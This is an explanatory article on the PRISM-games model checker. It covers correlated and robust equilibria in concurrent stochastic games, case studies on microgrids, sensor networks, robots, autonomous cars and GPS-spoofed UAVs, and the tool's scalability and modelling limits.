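In the fairest Nash equilibrium, all the cars nearly always yield, so every car does worse than in the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Fairness here means equal payoffs, even if they are equally bad. If the cars share a signal, a fair coin can decide whether car 2 goes or the other two do, and every car's average payoff is 0.

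A signal can also raise the total. Suppose car 2's driver is reckless and gets −4.5 instead of −1,000 when all three cars proceed. Car 2 would then proceed rather than yield to the other two, and the best total in any Nash equilibrium falls from 5 to −5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the best correlated equilibrium is still for car 2 to yield while the others proceed. This cannot be exactly right, since car 2 would gain 0.5 by disobeying. But a signal that also tells car 1 to yield about once in 2,000 times deters car 2, because proceeding would then risk a collision with a payoff of −1,000. Car 1 obeys if the signal very occasionally lets car 2 proceed instead. The total is then about 4.99.

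Correlated equilibria are also much faster to compute. For one three-player game with four actions each, finding the best Nash equilibrium took 598.5 seconds and finding the best correlated one took 0.08. With eight players and two actions each, the Nash computation timed out after 30 minutes, while the correlated one took 0.3 seconds. Finding the fairest correlated equilibrium took 2.9 seconds in the first game and timed out in the second. Much of that extra time probably comes from encoding fairness with "if–then" constraints, which required a slower solver. An ordinary linear program that minimises the distance between an upper and a lower limit on all the payoffs gives the same answer.

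The third extension allows more than two coalitions with separate goals. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) added it for games where the goals are eventually settled. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues explain why this is harder in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022). With two players, linear programming can find the probabilities once we know which actions each player uses. With three, a player's expected payoff from an action involves products of the other two players' probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. The tool goes through the possible combinations of used actions, discards those that an SMT solver shows to be impossible, and passes the rest to a nonlinear optimiser. Three players with four actions each already have 15³ = 3,375 combinations.

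### Probabilities known only as intervals

All these calculations assume exact probabilities. A designer who has estimated a radio's success rate from test data might know only that it lies between 0.88 and 0.92. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by Angel He and David Parker, extends PRISM-games to two-player games in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit.

In the zero-sum case, He and Parker add an imaginary player called nature, who chooses the actual probabilities within the limits to harm player 1. Nature and player 2 have the same goal, so they form a coalition. The result is an ordinary concurrent game with an extra state after each pair of actions, where nature chooses. They proved that this game has the same value as the original and that it does not matter whether nature chooses before or after the players.

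The tool avoids building the larger game by computing the worst-case expected value for each pair of actions directly. It gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns what remains to the worst states first, up to their maximums. Suppose three next states have values 1, 0.5 and 0, with probabilities in the ranges 0.4–0.6, 0.2–0.4 and 0.1–0.3. The minimums add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, the state with value 0 gets 0.2 and the state with value 0.5 gets 0.1. The expected value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.65 at the midpoints of the ranges. The tool enters the expected value for each pair of actions in the state's table, which it solves as before.

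If both radio probabilities are uncertain by 0.02, for example, user 1's guarantee falls from 0.55 to 0.53. Nature chooses the probabilities separately for every state and pair of actions, even when they all come from the same physical quantity, so the results can be too pessimistic. Every possible transition must also have a lower probability limit above zero, so the modeller still has to know which transitions can happen.

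For players with separate goals, He and Parker look for a robust equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the limits. Taking turns is a robust equilibrium in the radio example, since transmitting alone succeeds with probability at least 0.88, while transmitting at the same time succeeds with probability at most 0.22.

Here nature tries to minimise the players' total. The tool can again calculate nature's choice for each pair of actions first, which leaves a bimatrix game for the existing search. An equilibrium of that game is only a candidate, because it is stable under the probabilities that give the lowest total, but a player might gain by deviating under others. For each player, the tool therefore fixes the other's strategy and calculates the most that player could gain by deviating under the probabilities most favourable to the deviation. It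 discards the candidate if either player could gain more than ε, and picks the remaining one with the best worst-case total.

Sometimes no robust equilibrium exists. Suppose player 2 must choose between two actions whose success probabilities, p and q, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and player 1 has no influence on the outcome. If p is larger, only the first action is a best reply, and if q is larger, only the second is. No single strategy, random or not, is best in both cases, although an equilibrium exists for any particular p and q. The difficulty comes from requiring a best reply under all probabilities rather than from a conflict between the players, since only player 2's decision matters. A cautious player 2 could take either action and be sure of a success probability of at least 0.4. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 is never more than 0.1 below the best reply, so it would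 count as a robust ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.1.

He and Parker tested the extension on the models from the 2020 paper, usually widening each probability by 0.01 in both directions. These are some of the times in seconds, on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Model | Property | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on a 12 × 12 grid | zero-sum | 20,450 | 16.2 | 31.7 |
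| User-centric network | zero-sum | 104,897 | 3,526 | 3,729 |
| Aloha (users resending after collisions) | zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 4,670 | 4,261 |
| Robots on an 8 × 8 grid | equilibrium | 3,970 | 1.0 | 54.7 |
| Robots on a 12 × 12 grid | equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,896 |
| Medium access (shared channel) | equilibrium | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 |
| Aloha with a deadline | equilibrium | 72,566 | 4.0 | 3,306 |

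In the zero-sum tests, using intervals at most doubled the time. The large Aloha model took less time with intervals because value iteration needed fewer rounds. Computing equilibria took far longer, with the time for the larger robot model rising from under 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

He and Parker say that the equilibrium method handled models of up to 0.4 million states within two hours. This figure seems to come from the last model in the table, listed with 413,035 states. Their appendix and the 2020 paper both give 72,566 for the same settings, so the limit shown by these tests is probably lower.

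In practice, the tool found no robust equilibrium when two robots each tried to minimise their expected number of steps, although the model with exact probabilities has an equilibrium.

Some of the zero-sum results for costs also need care. One robot's minimum expected number of steps on the 12 × 12 grid was 13.15 with exact probabilities and 12.84 with intervals. The intervals contain the exact probabilities, so the worst case for the robot cannot be lower than 13.15. Nature must have been helping the robot in this test, presumably because the method always has nature reduce the value, even when the player also wants to reduce it. Anyone using the extension to limit a cost should check whether nature is raising or lowering that cost.

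## What the case studies found and how large a model can be

Chen and colleagues first used the tool to examine an energy-sharing scheme that Hildmann and Saffre had designed and simulated. The scheme worked well in the simulations, where every household followed the rules. Chen and colleagues asked whether a household would do better by breaking them.

### Households sharing a microgrid

A microgrid supplies a neighbourhood from local sources such as wind and solar power, so it works best if the households do not all use electricity at once. In Hildmann and Saffre's scheme, a manager contacts a random household at each step. That household has a load to run with a probability that follows the daily demand curve. The cost of running a load for one step equals the number of loads running in the neighbourhood at that step. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts its load;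 otherwise it starts the load with an agreed probability.

Chen and colleagues modelled two to seven households, each as one player, over three days of 16 steps each. Loads lasted one to four steps, and the cost limit was 1.5. A household's value in each step was the number of loads it was running divided by the cost of running one. They found the agreed probability that was best when every household complied, and fixed it. Then they let coalitions of different sizes ignore the limit and computed the highest expected total value per member.

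Individuals and small groups that ignored the limit did better than any larger coalition. The definition of value helps explain this. If n households are each running one load, each gets 1/n, so their values always add up to 1. The households as a group gain only by moving loads into steps when nothing else would be running. A single household can also gain at a neighbour's expense. If it starts a load while only one neighbour is running one, it gets 1/2 instead of nothing, and the neighbour's value falls from 1 to 1/2.

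Chen and colleagues then changed the rules so that the manager could cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. With this change, cooperation among all the households became the best option, and small groups could no longer gain by deviating.

The earlier simulations could not have found the problem because they included no cheating. A simulation with cheats would have tested only the kinds of cheating its designers thought of, whereas PRISM-games searched all the strategies the model allowed. But the weakness and the remedy were both shown in a model with at most seven households, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on a real microgrid.

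### Sensors agreeing on a target

In the second case study, sensors must agree on the best of three targets, with qualities 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each sensor has a preferred target and a confidence level of 1 or 2. When it wakes, it either explores a random target, which it may then prefer, or compares preferences with another sensor. If the two disagree, one adopts the other's preference, with odds that depend on the quality of their targets and their confidence.

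A parameter γ sets the weight given to confidence. With γ = 2, a sensor with confidence 2 in the worst target has an even chance of converting a sensor with confidence 1 in the best target, because 0.25 × 2² = 1 × 1².

In models with three to five sensors, Chen and colleagues let a coalition of sensors choose its actions freely and assumed that the remaining sensors, which might be faulty, worked against it. Even without control of a few sensors, the coalition could guarantee agreement on the best target in about the same expected time as the original algorithm. A large coalition's best strategy was only slightly faster than that algorithm.

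They also studied recovery from a state in which every sensor preferred the worst target. Here the results depended on what counted as recovery:

- If it meant reaching a state from which the coalition could bring about agreement on the best target within 10 steps, with probability above 0.9, larger coalitions recovered faster.
- If it meant reaching a state from which the coalition could do so using less than 0.5 millijoules of energy on average, a single sensor outperformed every larger coalition.

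Chen and colleagues concluded that small coalitions can use resources more efficiently, but they counted only the energy used by the coalition's own members. Five sensors therefore had to share an allowance that a single sensor had to itself. The allowance was also small, given that each communication used 1 millijoule and each exploration 0.1 millijoules. The result does not show that the network as a whole uses less energy when the coalition has only one sensor.

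### Robots and cars

In their 2020 paper on version 3.0, Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled two robots crossing a 10-by-10 grid in opposite directions. Obstacles could randomly disrupt their moves, and a collision made both robots fail. Each robot's goal was to reach the other side within a fixed number of moves. The average probability of success was higher when both robots followed an equilibrium than when one robot pursued the goal alone.

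Part of this difference comes from assuming that the single-handed case is zero-sum, with the second robot trying to make the first fail, even by crashing into it. The comparison, made entirely within the model, therefore measures how much a designer gains by controlling both robots.

The autonomous driving study has two players, a car and its environment. The car chooses its route and how to react to hazards such as pedestrians, obstacles and traffic jams. According to the overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the probabilities of the hazards came from real statistics about each road. The car's objectives are to reach its destination, avoid accidents and use good roads. PRISM-games used maps of two real villages to compute strategies with the best trade-offs between these objectives. The overview mentions no test of the strategies in a car.

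### Unmanned aircraft

PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* describes work with Lu Feng, Laura Humphrey and Ufuk Topcu on an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) that watches a road network. The UAV does most of the piloting, while a human operator steers the camera and sometimes chooses the next road. The operator's workload, skill and fatigue affect the mission. Where the analysts could not assign probabilities to the operator's behaviour, they used a two-player game. The tool then computed the trade-off between finishing quickly and staying out of restricted zones.

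Elfar, Wang and Pajic of Duke University, none of them PRISM-games developers, studied a harder problem in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019). In their case study, an attacker can falsify a UAV's GPS signal. When the UAV flies north, for example, the attacker can divert it north-east or north-west without the UAV detecting it. The operator can check the UAV's true position by comparing the camera picture with a map, but the check may fail.

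In PRISM-games, every player sees the full state, so the UAV's strategy could react to an attack that a real UAV would not notice. Elfar and colleagues avoided this by delaying the attacker's choices. In their model, the UAV makes several moves, which the tool stores in a queue. The attacker then makes one choice for each stored move, but only when the operator checks the position. The UAV cannot react to the attacks because they have not happened yet in the model.

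This order gives the attacker an advantage because it knows the UAV's moves in advance, so the results are conservative. Elfar and colleagues warn that some systems may have no strategy that meets the requirements.

On an 8-by-8 map, the UAV needed at least three position checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target. With three, its probability of success was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on the attacker. In one part of the map, if attacks could begin after two moves, a check after the fourth move was the most likely to succeed.

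In a companion paper, *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues ran experiments with human operators to learn how they locate a UAV. Such experiments can supply realistic probabilities for the model, but they do not test the finished strategy in flight.

### Software, security and markets

Self-adaptive software adjusts its own configuration as conditions change. Cámara, Moreno, Garlan and others modelled it as a game between the software and its environment. One system they studied was industrial middleware that manages sensor networks in renewable energy plants. They wanted a policy for adapting in advance that would still work under the worst conditions the model allowed. A later study by some of the same researchers applied this approach to cloud systems.

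In the security case studies, the players are usually an attacker and a defender. Researchers have used PRISM-games to find defences against attacks that flood an internet name server with traffic, and to calculate the probability and cost of attacks on a system that tracks goods with radio tags.

Three smaller examples in the 2020 paper each illustrate one feature of the tool:

- **Simultaneous moves.** Two investors play against a stock market that can bar investments. A turn-based model lets the market see their choices first, which makes their maximum profit unrealistically low.
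- **Incentives.** Two players decide how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows by a factor f before they divide it equally. Changing f alters both the players' profits in equilibrium and the inequality between them.
- **Time.** A protocol transfers information so that neither party can later deny taking part. A dishonest recipient may try to get the information without acknowledging it. The timed game showed that the honest sender cannot prevent this but can delay it.

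*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys applications of the wider field, including robots in offices and care homes and a sea trial in which underwater vehicles outperformed hand-designed policies. *Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Parker, 2020) reports that the robots ran autonomously for hundreds of hours. Both applications used models with a single decision-maker. The game studies described here have no comparable record of use in physical systems.

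### How large a model can be

The table gives some of the developers' measurements. The 2012 and 2018 tests ran on a 2.80 GHz PC with 32 GB of memory, and the 2020 tests on a 2.10 GHz Intel Xeon with 8 GB available to the program. The times exclude building the model, which took another 211 seconds for seven households.

| Model | Year | Type of problem | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microgrid, 5 households | 2012 | turn-based | 743,904 | 61.9 |
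| Microgrid, 7 households | 2012 | turn-based | 6,241,312 | 1,054.8 |
| Driving, Charlton | 2018 | turn-based, three objectives | 501 | 2,603 |
| Driving, Islip | 2018 | turn-based, three objectives | 1,527 | 1,968 |
| Two robots | 2020 | simultaneous, zero-sum | 159,202 | 114.5 |
| Two robots | 2020 | simultaneous, equilibrium | 159,202 | 1,080 |
| Investors | 2020 | simultaneous, equilibrium | 478,761 | 13,110 |
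| Aloha | 2020 | simultaneous, equilibrium | 3,334,681 | 3,129 |
| Task scheduling | 2020 | timed, turn-based | 659,948 | 89.7 |

The number of states in a model doesn't reliably predict how long the tool takes to analyse it. A driving model with 501 states took more than twice as long as a microgrid model with over six million, because the tool had to compute a whole region of trade-offs for each state of the driving model. The smaller driving model also took longer than the larger one.

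Solving the tables of actions takes most of the time in games with simultaneous moves, so the number of choices per state matters more than in turn-based games. The robot model has about 68 transitions per state, compared with about 3 in the largest microgrid model. Computing an equilibrium instead of a zero-sum value made the robot problem more than nine times slower to solve. The number of players has little direct effect on these calculations because the tool groups them into two coalitions.

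However, more players make the model itself larger. The sensor model has 1,240 states with three sensors, 11,645 with four and 100,032 with five, so each extra sensor multiplies the number by about nine. If this growth, known as state explosion, continued at the same rate, ten sensors would require several billion states.

Planning further ahead also makes the model larger. In the Duke model, allowing seven moves between position checks instead of four raised the number of states from 11,608 to 876,550. The larger model took 232 seconds to build and 6 seconds to check. Elfar and colleagues limited the growth by dividing the mission at each successful check. The UAV's true position is known at that point, so they could solve each stage as a separate game and then combine the results in a model with 6,212 states.

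The symbolic engine's compact storage helps with some large turn-based models. Parker wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how to extend this approach to simultaneous moves, because decision diagrams are poorly suited to solving the payoff tables. He also wrote that there had been limited progress on analysing systems component by component.

### What the models leave out

Requiring full observation is a serious restriction for robots and vehicles, which rely on imperfect sensors. The Duke method works because a successful check reveals the UAV's exact position, but a car that receives a continuous stream of slightly wrong measurements never gets an exact position. Kwiatkowska's *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (2016) listed partial information among the field's main challenges, and Parker noted seven years later that there was still much less work on it for games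 than for single decision-makers.

The tool also needs a finite number of states, so the modeller must divide continuous quantities such as position and speed into steps. Smaller steps make the model much larger, but steps that are too coarse can hide a near miss between two vehicles. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the methods in PRISM-games also require an explicit model of the transitions. Someone must therefore estimate any unknown probabilities before the analysis can begin.

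Neural networks make both problems harder. A car may use one to recognise pedestrians in camera images, which have a vast number of possible values. One option is to measure how often the network makes mistakes and include them in the model as random events. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' survey describes a framework of this general kind for mobile robots and for cars that share control with a driver. In PRISM-games, though, a strategy could depend on both the pedestrian's true position and the network's mistaken output, so it might brake for a pedestrian the real car had failed to detect.

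Rui Yan, Parker, Kwiatkowska and others have developed neuro-symbolic games to deal with such systems more directly. In these games, a neural network turns an agent's continuous surroundings into one of finitely many percepts, such as "pedestrian ahead", which the agent uses in choosing its action. The network divides the continuous space into regions, each producing a single percept. For zero-sum games, the algorithms can use these regions to compute values for whole sets of states at once, instead of replacing the space with a fixed grid. Scale remains a problem because a complicated network can produce many regions.

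The released tool does not appear to support neuro-symbolic games. Parker discusses them as a research direction, separately from the methods he says PRISM-games implements, and the tool's modelling language requires variables to have a finite range.
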